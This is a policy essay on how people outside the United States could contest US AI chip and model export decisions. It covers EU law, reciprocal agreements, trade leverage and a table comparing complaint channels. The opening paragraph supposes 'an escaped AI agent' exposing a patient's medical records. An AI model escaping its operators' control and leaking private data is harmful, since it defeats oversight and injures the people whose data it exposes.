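The EU could require any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to hear complaints from people the company harms elsewhere. It already has a similar law. From July 2029, its directive on corporate due diligence will require very large companies, including foreign ones with more than €1.5 billion in yearly EU sales, to accept complaints about human rights abuses in their operations. A patient in Manila whose records an escaped AI agent exposed might be able to complain under this directive.

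The directive's history also shows how easily such rights can be weakened. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The EU later exempted many companies and postponed the directive's start date. European businesses had lobbied for the same changes, so American pressure was probably only part of the reason.

A law like this binds companies but does not cover the US government's decisions. To reach those, the European Parliament and the member states would have to restrict American AI companies unless Washington gave foreigners a review of chip and model decisions, as EU law did for personal data. If Washington refused, American companies could lose billions of euros in sales. But European courts required this for data because EU residents' rights were at stake. A Malaysian data centre has no such rights, and European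 politicians would have to explain to voters why they were risking tariffs or the loss of access to the best models for its sake.

### Reciprocal agreements between states

States could also agree to hear complaints from each other's residents. Under the US Judicial Redress Act of 2015, citizens of designated countries can sue American agencies over certain misuses of their personal records, if those countries share information with US law enforcement and allow commercial data transfers. A similar agreement on AI could guarantee companies and hospitals in allied countries notice, reasons and a chance to reply before they lost access to chips or models.

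The president could create an administrative review by order, but only Congress could give foreigners a reliable right to sue. If the United States refused, Americans would miss out on any equivalent rights they would have gained abroad. Those rights would matter most in countries that make things American companies need, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The United States could decline to sign a proposal it disliked, so it would not have to retaliate. This is the most realistic of the designs, but it would help people in rich allied countries long before it helped anyone in Nairobi.

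### When a complainant's own government takes up the case

Malaysia is already talking to the US government about the November rule, mostly about how to comply. The trade minister said operators should follow it, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry plans to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it knows the requirements.

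Malaysia has reason not to defy the rule. CIMB, a bank, estimates that the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by at most 0.19 percentage points. Defiance could easily cost more, because the US Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion and put companies on the Entity List. Malaysia has some bargaining power because it packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips, but stopping that work would hurt its own workers first. The operator should ask its ministry for something small and specific, such as help in showing US officials that its customer checks are sound.

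Formal legal action between states is less promising. China complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls in December 2022 and has obtained no ruling. If Malaysia won such a case, the United States could block the result by appealing to a body that has had no judges for years. It could also argue that the organisation has no authority to review its security measures. Malaysia could not take the dispute to the International Court of Justice without American consent.

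### Joint action by countries with something to withhold

A single country can change American export policy if it controls an essential supply. In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chips. After the two presidents met, both countries suspended their measures for a year, which benefited thousands of companies even though none of them had won an appeal. The American suspension lasts until 9 November 2026, according to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations.

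Together, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have comparable power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies other equipment and materials, South Korea makes memory chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of Nvidia's processors. Their governments could make some of these exports conditional on the United States giving foreign customers a fair review. If it refused, its new chip factories and AI data centres would face delays and higher costs within months.

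These governments have so far used their position mainly to support American policy. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China after the United States pressed them to. All four depend on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts that the United States could withhold. It is hard to imagine them risking retaliation over an appeals procedure unless the United States had first cut off their own companies.

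The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to restrict trade, services and investment from a country that tries to coerce it, if enough member states agree. The EU considered using it in January 2026, when President Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat before the EU acted. The instrument could do more to protect a European complaints law from retaliation than to persuade the United States to create one.

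### The objections from secrecy and self-government

Governments have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. If BIS told the operator exactly why it distrusted a customer, the customer might learn what American spies knew and hide its ownership better. The Pentagon made this argument in *Hesai*, and the judges answered that the government must show why notice would be dangerous in the particular case. They did not require it to disclose classified evidence, only unclassified evidence. The export regulations already let the government show classified material to a judge in private. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, recommended ending the exemption of export controls from ordinary court review, with security safeguards.

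These replies justify an independent check, but the operator could still lose because of a secret file that may contain a mistake only the operator could spot. A summary of the accusation, or a special advocate like those in the US court that hears Europeans' surveillance complaints, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The other objection is that Americans should decide their own security policy through elections, which they could not do if foreigners had a veto. This is a convincing argument against a veto, but a hearing would not change who makes the final decision, and Congress could let the Commerce Secretary override a reviewer if the Secretary gave reasons. The United States is also regulating what a Malaysian company does in Malaysia, including with chips it already owns, so it can hardly argue that listening to people abroad interferes with its domestic affairs.

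Foreign leverage is harder to defend than a hearing for foreigners, because a threat to close a market pressures voters who never agreed to it. But the United States pressures other countries in the same way, and demanding fair procedure interferes much less with self-government than demanding a particular result. The argument for foreign pressure is much weaker when the aim is to set the pace of American AI development, because foreigners disagree about what that pace should be, even though it affects everyone.

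### The channels compared

| Channel | May a foreigner file? | Whom does it reach? | Can it obtain evidence? | Can it bind? | What does refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation under the GDPR | Yes, if an EU establishment is involved | Employers, lenders and others that hold the person's data | The person's data, and the logic of automated decisions | Through an authority or court | Fines and damages |
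| Request under Article 86 of the AI Act | Doubtful from outside the EU | Deployers of high-risk systems | The main reasons | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act | Probably | Companies that the Act covers | Yes, for the authority | Yes, but without compensation | Fines of up to 7% of turnover |
| GDPR complaint | Yes, if an EU establishment is involved | Companies that hold the person's data | Yes | Yes, and courts can review the outcome | Fines, which are hard to collect abroad |
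| Regulator in the complainant's own country | Yes, for residents | Foreign companies, at least on paper | Rarely from abroad | Yes, but hard to enforce | Little, without local staff or property |
| Appeal to a developer | Yes, with an account | That developer | Its own records | Only if the developer agrees | Very little |
| Complaint under China's generative AI rules | Unclear for users abroad | Services for the public in mainland China | Yes, for the authorities | Yes, for the authorities | Penalties or suspension |
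| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes | Meta | What Meta provides | Yes, on individual posts | Reputation |
| US consumer agency or state attorney general | Yes | US companies | Yes, if it investigates | Through a court or settlement | Penalties and court orders |
| Lawsuit against a US company | Yes, but the judge may send it abroad | US companies | Yes | Yes | Damages |
| OECD National Contact Point | Yes | Companies linked to participating countries | Only what the parties offer | No | Publicity, sometimes loss of state support |
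| Incident report to California or New York | Yes | The state office | Little, from a public report | No | Nothing, if the office ignores it |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Readers | Published material only | No | Publicity |
| European Ombudsman | EU citizens and residents; others at her discretion | EU institutions | Yes | No | Criticism, including in Parliament |
| Data Protection Review Court | Only about data from designated countries | US intelligence agencies | Yes, in secret | Yes | Possible loss of data transfers |
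| UN sanctions Ombudsperson | Yes, if on the Al-Qaida list | The sanctions committee | What governments share | Usually, for removals | Trouble enforcing sanctions |
| US export licence appeal | Yes, if directly affected | BIS | BIS's own files | Yes | Very little |
| Entity List removal request | Yes, if listed | The committee of US agencies | The agencies' own files | Yes, if all agree | Very little |
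| US court case about an export decision | Yes | The Commerce Department | Limited | Yes, but claims rarely succeed | Little, unless a judge intervenes |
| Chinese export licence reconsideration | Yes, if refused a licence | Chinese export authorities | Their own files | Yes | Very little |
| Appeal against a US order restricting a model | Arguably | BIS | BIS's own files | Yes, but probably too late | Lost sales for US developers |
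| New US visa application from abroad | Yes | The consulate | No | Only if the consul agrees | Almost nothing |
| Report or claim about US military harm | Yes | US armed forces | Their own investigation | Not for combat | Publicity |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Not against the United States or China | Neither | No | No | Nothing |
| UN special rapporteurs | Yes | Any government | Only by asking | No | Publicity |
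| Inter-American Commission | Yes | The United States, not China | Only by asking | No | Publicity |
| Objection to the pace of development | No channel exists | Nobody | No | No | Nothing |
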